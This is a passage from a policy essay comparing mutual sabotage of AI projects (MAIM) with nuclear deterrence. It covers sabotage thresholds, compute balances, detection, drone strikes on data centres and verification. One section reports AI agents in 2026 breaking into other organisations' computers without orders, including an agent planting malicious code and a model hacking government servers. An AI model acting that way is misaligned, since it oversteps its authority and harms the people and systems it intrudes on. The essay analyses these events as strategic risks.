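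Another useful test would be whether the lag grew if the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models for a year. If open developers stayed within a few months of what those companies had privately, they could evidently make progress without copying the companies' models. A lag of a year or more would mean that open models had kept close mainly because the leaders sold access, and that a leader seeking control could widen the gap by withholding it.

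## How a balance in computing power differs from nuclear deterrence

If the owner of the most chips keeps a large advantage even when models are released, people who want to prevent domination by any one actor may seek a balance of power. The obvious precedent is the nuclear balance, which many strategists credit with keeping the great powers from attacking each other. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it depends on data centres being vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that would survive one.

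### Waiting for an attack or acting before one

Under MAD, a government whose missiles would survive a surprise attack can retaliate an hour or a day later, so it doesn't need to fire at the first alarm. A government relying on MAIM has to act before its rival reaches superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, points out that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack.

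The threat of sabotage stops working once the rival project becomes unstoppable, and the government making the threat may not know in advance when that will happen. Suppose Chinese analysts put the chance that an American project becomes unstoppable at 2 per cent a month. Waiting six months for better evidence would carry about an 11 per cent risk of acting too late. Schelling thought secure retaliatory forces made the nuclear standoff safer because they removed this pressure to hurry. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, expect MAIM to bring that pressure back, and warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

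Protecting key sites also has opposite effects in the two systems. Burying a missile silo makes a nuclear standoff safer because the other side has less to gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM, burying a data centre looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the superpowers were safe because neither could disarm the other, and that MAIM would have them stand permanently ready to try something similar.

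Hendrycks and colleagues would point to the ABM Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union deliberately stayed vulnerable. Much of this disagreement is about whether a data centre is more like a missile silo or a missile shield. Protecting a country's data centres should calm everyone if it would use its AI mainly to withstand an attack and strike back, but should alarm everyone if it would use its AI mainly to disarm others. The same data centre could do both, and its owner could switch from one to the other without any change visible to a satellite.

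Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, treats data centres like missile silos. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and each invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse and defend their AI infrastructure and prepare their societies to keep working through disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar proposal and add that the United States should develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

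Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no country ever gets an opening to dominate the rest. If he is right, well-protected data centres do little harm. But if AI improved suddenly, a country that had followed his advice to protect its data centres would also have made its own bid for control very hard to stop.

### Enough warheads and enough chips

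A nuclear arsenal can be large enough to deter an enemy that has many more warheads, so a weaker country can stop building long before it catches up. Strategists call this sufficiency. If a government would do almost anything to avoid losing 20 cities, an enemy can deter it with 100 warheads that would survive an attack and get through, and another thousand would add little. For decades China had at most a few hundred warheads while the United States had thousands, yet American leaders had good reason not to attack.

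Chips may differ from nuclear weapons because their value depends on how far ahead their owner gets, so a country that is behind might never have enough to safely stop buying more. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of AI research grows with the square root of the number of chips. A country with a hundred times as many chips as its rival would do research ten times as fast, and would still do so if both doubled their stocks. The rival would have to quadruple its stock, while the leading country bought nothing, just to reduce the disadvantage to fivefold.

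If research instead hardly sped up beyond a million chips, because the remaining work depended on slow experiments, a country with a million would have little to fear from a country with ten million. Nobody knows where such a limit might be. It probably varies by task, and it could move as methods improve.

Battleships may be a better comparison than warheads, because fleets fought other fleets and their relative size mattered. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to limit their largest warships in a ratio of roughly 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese naval officers resented Japan's smaller share, and in 1934 Japan announced it would leave the treaty. Governments bargaining over shares of the world's computing power would probably have the same dispute.

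A country with nuclear weapons might not need many chips, though. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Like Winter-Levy, he thinks a state that could destroy some of its opponent's cities would stay dangerous to invade or blackmail, however far behind it was in AI. AI might give the country ahead new ways to hurt people at a distance, but both countries could already do that with nuclear weapons.

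Fearon doubts that any intelligence could remove this threat reliably, because a general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in a private room, and no AI could predict the choice before the order went out. Fearon also shares Lalwani's doubt that anyone could trust an AI's forecast about a strike that nobody could rehearse. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power needs only enough AI to keep its retaliatory forces safe, and sufficiency applies again. But he expects states to spend heavily, and perhaps dangerously, on restoring that safety whenever AI seems to threaten it.

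His argument weakens the case for both sabotage and racing, but leaders act on what they believe. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AI will affect stability more than its real abilities. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack.

### What a balance of compute could mean

The most literal balance would be an equal number of chips. Based on the 2025 figures, China would need five times as many chips as it has, or the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its own. Even equal stocks would not guarantee equal AI. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with far less training compute, so a secret improvement in methods could upset the balance even if nobody bought or moved any chips.

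Hendrycks and colleagues want equal vulnerability, which is closer to MAD because the weaker side doesn't have to match the stronger one. China could own a fifth as many chips as the United States and still disrupt American data centres. The vulnerability might not be mutual, however. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, since Russia can't otherwise compete. Russia also has few large AI projects to lose. The United States could not respond with similar sabotage, so it would have to threaten something else, whereas in a nuclear standoff each country has cities at stake.

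Governments could also agree on ceilings for computing power. In an analysis, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the industries that supply it. NIPP also warns that China, which is behind in chips and leading models, would gain by slowing everyone else down. This is a serious objection if the goal is for the United States to win, but someone who wants no winner may see it as an advantage that a ceiling restrains the leader most.

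Civilian and military uses of chips are hard to tell apart, even if the chips themselves are easy to count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to distinguish them. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to have identifying features, such as special hardware. That could help governments limit AI weapons, but it would not limit a civilian laboratory about to automate its own research.

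A ceiling on chips would cover that laboratory too. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends drawing red lines around chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, so that states could act long before anyone had a dangerous AI. MIRI is an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. This approach would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least waiting longer for them. The ceiling would also have to fall over time. If better methods doubled each chip's effective computing power every year, a fixed ceiling would allow eight times as much after three years.

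### Seven conditions for deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They think AI lacks four of them (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and are unsure whether it has the other three. The last column of the table gives MAIM supporters' replies.

| Feature of MAD | Problem in the case of AI | Supporters' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | AI advances in small steps | Intelligence recursion can be the line, and it needn't be exact |
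| States can see missiles coming | A project might be hidden, or outsiders might misjudge its power | Spying now, inspections later |
| States know who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | Sabotage can deter without attribution |
| Retaliatory forces survive | AI attacks might get through the defences | MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Owners can rebuild data centres or move the work | Delay is useful too |
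| Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves | Developers could lose control of AI | Rivals have another reason to stop reckless projects |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think this way about AI | Norms will change as the danger becomes clear |

Hendrycks and Khoja think most of this comparison is irrelevant because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution. They are right that some of the seven conditions matter less as a result. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often been shaky.

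Other conditions matter more under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A government knows when nuclear missiles have hit it, but a government that relies on sabotage has to recognise a danger before it has done any harm. Sabotage also needs a higher rate of success than nuclear retaliation. If nine-tenths of a country's retaliatory missiles failed, the rest might still destroy several cities, but if sabotage disabled nine-tenths of an AI project, the developers might finish with what was left. Uncertainty about whether everything will work therefore discourages a nuclear attacker but encourages a government bidding for control of AI.

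The victim of sabotage can also threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. In effect, MAD already protects the data centres of any country with a secure second-strike capability.

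The protection isn't complete. Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, although neither side could be sure where that threshold was. But such attacks are the least likely to stop a large project. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think hitting a few weak points would be enough, because developers depend on huge data centres and fragile supply chains. They are probably right for now, but this is less likely to stay true if governments prepare for sabotage.

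Shared understanding could develop, but with nuclear weapons it took time. The historian Niall Ferguson notes that in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, Kissinger was still explaining why a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be believable. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), Ferguson argues that AI needs the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, and has neither. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAD would have seemed absurd to many in 1930. Governments had decades to get used to it, and during that time they came close to war over Berlin and Cuba.

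### How likely sabotage has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja set retaliation aside, which makes MAIM depend on denial. It is therefore subject to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection that a country may as well try, since it ends up without its project whether or not it tries.

A short calculation makes the objection exact. Let *G* be what a state would gain from a successful bid after paying for it, *C* the cost of the project, *P* any further punishment for a failed bid, and *d* the chance that sabotage stops the project. On average, a bid is worth

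(1 − *d*)*G* − *d*(*C* + *P*).

Sabotage deters the state when this is negative, which requires

*d* > *G*/(*G* + *C* + *P*).

If a prize is worth 100 and the project to win it costs 5, sabotage that destroyed only the project would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it. With a punishment of 200, a success rate of about 33 per cent would be enough. The table gives the thresholds for these and other cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

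| Situation | No further punishment (*P* = 0) | Heavy punishment (*P* = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize 100, project costs 5 | 95% | 33% |
| Developers can try again for 1 | 99% | 33% |
| Protection against sabotage raises the cost to 30 | 77% | 30% |
| The state fears losing control of its AI, so the prize is worth only 40 | 89% | 16% |
| The state expects its rival to win otherwise, so the prize is worth 200 | 98% | 49% |

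The cost of the project makes little difference unless it is large compared with the prize. If the state has already spent the money, stopping won't recover it, so *C* no longer affects the decision. Without punishment, only certain failure would then deter the state. This is the objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in its purest form, and it suggests that sabotage is more likely to prevent a project than to persuade a government to abandon one.

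Sabotage is even less reliable because developers can easily try again, so a saboteur has to succeed every time. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can go back to a copy they saved before the damage. If each act of sabotage had an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping an attempt, the chance of stopping five in a row would be only about one in three.

Mueller also argues that defenders who make an attack likely to fail won't discourage it much if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. Some ways of attacking AI projects take very few resources, so developers will probably keep building and rivals will probably keep interfering. MIRI reports this pattern in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. A few games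 can't predict what governments would do.

Punishment lowers the threshold most, provided the threat is believable. If leaders thought there was only a one in ten chance that a rival would impose a punishment of 200, the threat would deter them only as much as a certain punishment of 20, and the threshold would rise from 33 to 80 per cent. Governments would therefore have to make their threats more convincing, for instance by announcing them publicly. That would give up much of the secrecy that makes sabotage relatively safe. Several conditions on Wildeford and Delaney's list would also matter again, because a state threatening wider retaliation needs a red line that its rival recognises and forces that its rival can't destroy first.

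Fear of losing control lowers the value of finishing the project. In the fourth row of the table, a state sees a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and considers that as bad as success is good, which reduces the value of a completed project from 100 to 40. At a 50 per cent chance, the project would be worth nothing, and the state would have no reason to start it even without an outside threat. Convincing evidence that superintelligence is hard to control might therefore discourage states more than better sabotage would, although it could have the opposite effect on a government that thought its rival would go ahead regardless.

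The formula assumes that leaders care only about the average outcome. MIRI notes that governments often avoid risks, and might refuse to spend a fortune on a project with a 90 per cent chance of failure even if the potential gain made it worthwhile on average. But frightened governments also take risks they would normally refuse, and the last row of the table describes a frightened government.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can help even when it fails to deter. This fits the formula in two places. Spending on protection increases the losses from a failed bid, as in the third row, and early, limited sabotage makes the threat of later punishment more believable.

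Delay may matter more in AI than the critics think. If the United States is only four to six months ahead of China, sabotage that delayed the American project by six months would erase its lead. China would not have to destroy the project, as long as it could continue its own. If both countries were delayed by six months, the gap would stay the same, but both would have six more months for safety research and negotiation.

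Delaney estimates how likely all this is. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does expect this, he gives Chinese sabotage about a 60 per cent chance of delaying American AI by at least six months, and then gives the United States about a 60 per cent chance of backing down. Multiplying the three gives roughly 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgments, and someone who gave each step 80 per cent would get 51 per cent. Delaney also says China could avoid the choice altogether by following the leader closely enough that no decisive gap opens.

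### Reactors and centrifuges

Attacks on nuclear programmes may be a better guide to MAIM than nuclear deterrence is, and governments have several decades of experience with them.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq lost its most obvious route to plutonium, but Saddam Hussein's government then began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though other experts have questioned his reliability.

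Scholars disagree about whether the raid worked. Its defenders argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Sceptics reply that French engineers and international inspectors would have made it difficult to use the reactor for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path but also set off a new, secret weapons programme. War and inspections ended that programme after 1991. An attack doesn't always provoke a bigger effort, however. Syria apparently did not rebuild the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

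Stuxnet is closer to the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials reportedly thought it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, while some outside experts thought the effect was much smaller. Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant in late 2009 and about 19,000 nationwide when it signed a nuclear agreement in 2015. Sabotage may have allowed more time for the negotiations that produced the agreement, but the programme kept growing.

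A later incident seems to have sped up Iran's enrichment of uranium. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the same plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade than before. Iran may have wanted to do this anyway, but the sabotage gave it a reason to do it immediately.

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. President Trump said the attacks had obliterated them. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attacks, inspectors had recorded about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The bombing destroyed buildings and equipment, but it also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the inspectors, who could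 no longer verify where the uranium was.

An AI project would be easier to disrupt than a nuclear weapons programme in that its chips are concentrated in buildings that are difficult to hide, and a country that lost tens of thousands of them might wait a long time for replacements. But it would be harder to disrupt in that developers can store copies of a model's weights in many places, which nobody can do with enriched uranium, so destroying a data centre would remove the computing power but leave most of the knowledge.

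A two-year delay is modest for a nuclear programme that has lasted for decades, but it would be enormous in AI, where leading countries are months apart. Rapid progress in AI also limits how long the saboteur can rely on the result, since the victim's next data centre might have far better chips than the one it lost.

### When the target was a great power

Israel and the United States bombed countries that had no nuclear weapons. MAIM is supposed to restrain nuclear-armed states, and governments have been much more cautious about attacking a major power's nuclear programme.

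Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The White House disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the general in charge of its war college, who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Eisenhower later said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

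The United States came closer to attacking China. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask whether Soviet leaders might cooperate in stopping the Chinese nuclear programme, possibly by force, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. Officials under President Johnson studied air strikes and sabotage the following year. A State Department analysis concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack, and that China could eventually rebuild. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

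In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked, but China agreed to border talks that autumn, and some historians think fear of a Soviet strike helped persuade it. This is probably the best precedent for the hope that threatening a preventive attack can make a rival negotiate, although the talks were about the border and China kept its nuclear weapons.

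These cases suggest that a great power may plan a preventive attack for years and then accept its rival's new weapon. American leaders could accept a Chinese bomb partly because their own nuclear forces would still deter China from using it. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralize its nuclear forces would have no comparable deterrent, and might take a risk that Johnson's advisers refused.

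## Whether rivals could detect and stop a bid for control

A government willing to attack a rival's AI project would first have to know that the project was a bid for control, and would then need some way of stopping it. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, draws on general studies of deterrence for a checklist. Deterrence works, he argues, when:

1. nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
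2. other states can monitor the line;
3. they can communicate clearly where it is;
4. the state making the threat is able to carry it out;
5. it is willing to carry it out;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the other state would gain;
7. the other state responds to costs and benefits.

The last three depend on what leaders want and fear, but the first four are mostly matters of fact, and several events of 2026 bear on them.

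### A line that nobody visibly crosses

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at intelligence recursion, in which no human does the research. But AI takes over research gradually. Suppose it does its share of the work 100 times faster than people would. By the formula for partial automation given earlier, research overall speeds up about 9 times when AI does 90 per cent of the work, 17 times at 95 per cent and 50 times at 99 per cent. A laboratory that kept a few people on the last 1 per cent would therefore work 50 times faster than before without crossing the line. A rival could object at a lower threshold, such as 90 per cent, but it would have to explain why 89 per cent was acceptable.

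Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing" in disputes such as those over Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a war. He adds that developers can't say in advance which model will matter. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a finished model can improve further when people give it new tools. A foreign government's spies would therefore be looking for information that the developers themselves don't have.

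Abecassis's alternative is to draw the red line around chip factories or large concentrations of compute. This line meets the first three conditions much better, because outsiders can see a factory and nobody can train a leading model without a great many chips. States would then use the threat to deter one another from developing advanced AI at all, instead of from taking the last dangerous step. The United States and China already own large AI data centres, so a line low enough to be safe might require both to shut some down.

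Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to leave rivals months or years to act, while Abecassis worries about days or weeks. The difference matters because a response takes time. Suppose spies needed two months to discover that a laboratory had handed its research over to AI, analysts needed another month to convince their government, and the government needed a month to act. A year-long recursion would leave eight months to spare, but a three-month one would end before the government had finished acting. Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

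Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can deter, as American threats about cyberattacks seem to, but a recursion might begin without any event that outsiders could see. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack took down the power grid, and the only doubt would be whether the damage was bad enough to bring a nuclear response. Their better argument is that inspections introduced to watch for recursion could later help states enforce an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

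### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make when monitoring its rivals. It might miss a real breakthrough, such as a powerful new model design. Or it might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and prepare sabotage.

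Unless its intelligence improves, a government can miss fewer real bids for control only by raising more false alarms, and it can raise fewer false alarms only by missing more real bids. Suppose its agencies receive 1,000 worrying reports about foreign AI projects, and 50 of them concern a real bid. The table uses made-up but plausible error rates to show what happens as the agencies demand less proof before raising the alarm.

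| Proof required | Real bids missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 19 | 61% |
| Moderate | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Weak | 1 | 285 | 15% |

A government that fears for its survival will act on weak evidence. If ignoring a real bid would be 20 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, attacking looks worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Weak evidence easily meets that threshold, though about six in seven of the resulting attacks would hit harmless projects. If attacking a harmless project could start a nuclear war, and the government considered that mistake as bad as ignoring a real bid, it would need evidence strong enough to make it at least 50 per cent sure that the bid was real.

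Arnold fears that each side will consider the mistakes the other might make as well as its own. A government that expects its rival to attack on weak evidence has a reason to attack first, much like the two suspicious sides in Schelling's game.

The best argument that rivals could detect a bid for control is the size of the data centres it would require. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). If Iran can find such a site, China and the United States can too. But knowing where a site is doesn't tell rivals whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new AI.

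Chip counts can also mislead. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had on comparable models. Arnold cites reports that R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and he thinks intelligence agencies should track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data as closely as hardware. R1 is only partial evidence that agencies could miss a bid for control, since DeepSeek was catching up, not pulling ahead. But it is worrying that officials learned what DeepSeek had achieved because the company published it, since a state seeking control would keep its progress secret.

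Rivals are harder to monitor when development is spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, many with more than one site, and several more in allied European countries. He expects monitoring to be easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese companies operate in a closed society with close ties to the state. But many Chinese companies publish their model weights, which helps American analysts.

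This imbalance might help deterrence for now. The United States is ahead, so an American bid is the one that most needs detecting, and China is probably best placed to notice it. The advantage would disappear if American laboratories adopted the security that Aschenbrenner and others recommend. Either government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was. And a spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal some of its methods, so the laboratory has good reason to keep spies out even if their reports would reassure everyone.

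Rivals will probably notice a very large project and have a fair idea of its computing power. They are much less likely to know its purpose, which they would need to know before attacking it.

### What Iranian drones did to Amazon

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

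Amazon divides its UAE operation into three separate zones so that it can keep running if it loses one, but Iranian drones disabled two. Banking apps and a delivery service stopped working, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, in The Wall Street Journal, reports that over six months later, more than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and only five had been restored at each. Amazon told customers in September that it could not recover data they had stored only in one of the UAE zones, Haranas reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

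Iran's attacks showed that a medium-sized military power can disable commercial data centres for longer than most estimates of America's lead over China in AI. Data centres built for AI are usually larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. Their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders and don't protect against missiles.

The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers are weaker evidence about stopping an AI project. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military work there, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Iran was not trying to halt the development of a model. Most of the work could also move to other sites. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as local and limited, and Amazon advised its customers to shift to other regions. Customers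 permanently lost only what they had not copied elsewhere. An AI developer with copies of its weights elsewhere would similarly keep its model, though it would lose time and chips.

The attacks are also weak evidence about willingness, the fifth condition. Iran was already at war when it fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, which has no nuclear weapons and whose data centres lie within 200 miles of Iran. China would have to decide in peacetime whether to attack sites on American soil, thousands of miles away.

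Construction continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf despite higher insurance costs and renewed Iranian threats, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). However, The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI, the intended first tenant of the Abu Dhabi complex, had still not signed a lease. So far the threat of attack seems to have made these projects slower and more expensive, which is also what critics of MAIM expect sabotage to do.

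### How much delay an attack buys

The delay is roughly the share of computing power lost multiplied by the time needed to replace it. If replacement takes six months, a project that loses its only site loses six months of work. A project spread evenly over ten sites that loses three of them runs at 70 per cent of its former speed for six months, losing about 1.8 months of work. If a chip shortage extended replacement to 18 months, the first project would lose 18 months and the second about 5.4.

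These figures assume that the developer has no spare chips, but a company with millions of customers could move many of the chips that run its chatbot to research. An attacker might therefore have to disable most of the company's business to stop the project, which would look much more like an act of war than a limited attempt to stop one dangerous experiment.

Abecassis also doubts that any single attack could reach enough of a large project to stop it. Different organisations run different equipment at different sites, and the owners would probably notice trouble at the first few sites in time to protect the rest. Even physical strikes failed to halt development in the tabletop exercises he has seen, though the organisers decide how much damage an attack does, so the results partly reflect their assumptions.

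He asks why, if sabotage works, governments have done no more than restrict exports to stop their rivals' AI projects. Perhaps nobody yet thinks a rival is close to dominance, or governments doubt they could stop one that was. Sabotage may also have happened in secret, so the apparent restraint is hard to interpret.

Hardening would reduce the damage further. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking its plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single ten-square-mile site. The campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* adds that officials were considering blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the company leading the project, said work was progressing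 as planned and the details were under continuous review.

Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that hardening is expensive, since each gigawatt of AI capacity already costs an estimated $50 billion or more. The UAE's plans make it harder to accept their other claim, that insisting on hardening reveals a government's hostile intentions. The UAE has an obvious reason to protect its data centres, and nobody thinks it is about to dominate the world. Any government that wants to bury its AI projects can now point to what happened to Amazon, and its rivals will struggle to tell whether it fears drones or is preparing a bid for control. It would also be harder to persuade a country that had seen the pictures from the Gulf to sign the agreement Hendrycks and colleagues want, which would rule out hardening data centres.

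### When an accident looks like an attack

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without being ordered to. Biddle recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that this had happened during internal tests. According to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. In September, while the Chinese president was visiting Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this was the first sign that AI might commit hostile acts with no political decision behind them.

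Australia is an American ally, so its officials could ask OpenAI what had happened and expect an honest answer. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese investigators would have found an American company's AI inside their most sensitive project, and their government would have had to decide whether to believe it got there by accident. A real saboteur could also claim it was an accident. The more often such accidents happen, the more believable that claim becomes, which makes a mistaken war less likely but gives cover to deliberate attacks.

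Sabotage may deter without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but they also want early, limited sabotage to work as a warning. The warning will fail if developers mistake the sabotage for a fault in their own equipment or for somebody else's runaway agent. And if the victim blames the wrong country, any retaliation will fall on a government that wasn't responsible.

AI can also produce false evidence of a threat. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the details. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information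 about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the mistake.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, so some of this may be wrong. If the account is broadly right, the second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look like finished intelligence. A warning about a foreign AI project would probably combine the same kinds of sources. It would also be harder to check, because sailors can board a ship and open its containers, but nobody can tell by looking at a rack of chips whether the research running on it is forbidden. Officials caught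 the mistake about the ship by taking a second look, which a government might not do if it thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence.

### Counting chips, visiting sites and checking the work

Governments would make fewer such mistakes if they could check on each other openly. The proposed checks fall into three layers, each revealing more than the last.

| Method | What it would show | What it could miss | Readiness in 2026 |
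|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | How much computing power is where | Smuggled chips, better algorithms, what the chips are doing | Closest to use, because few factories make advanced chips and large sites are visible |
| Site inspection | Whether declared equipment, power use and records match | Undeclared sites, work hidden among ordinary tasks | Familiar from nuclear treaties, but no treaty opens AI data centres to foreign inspectors |
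| Confidential checks of workloads | Whether a training run kept to agreed limits, without revealing its code | Work on chips outside the system | Experimental |

The third method would use chips that produce a mathematical proof of how their owner has used them. Hendrycks and Khoja call recent work on verification "early yet promising". In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, cites a study that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow tasks. But Daley considers it conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile state.

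Getting inspections started is also a problem. MIRI's critique calls it circular to demand them by threatening sabotage, because a state would be threatening to punish violations it couldn't detect until inspections began. The state could threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give warning without requiring either country to stop training. He draws on the nuclear test-ban talks to identify what could go wrong.

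In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to be able to visit the site. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. If a country had 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a bomb, inspectors choosing at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. If better instruments narrowed the list to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 per cent. Scientists could calculate these odds, but each government had to decide which odds it would accept. The two governments failed to agree on this and other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which needed inspection most.

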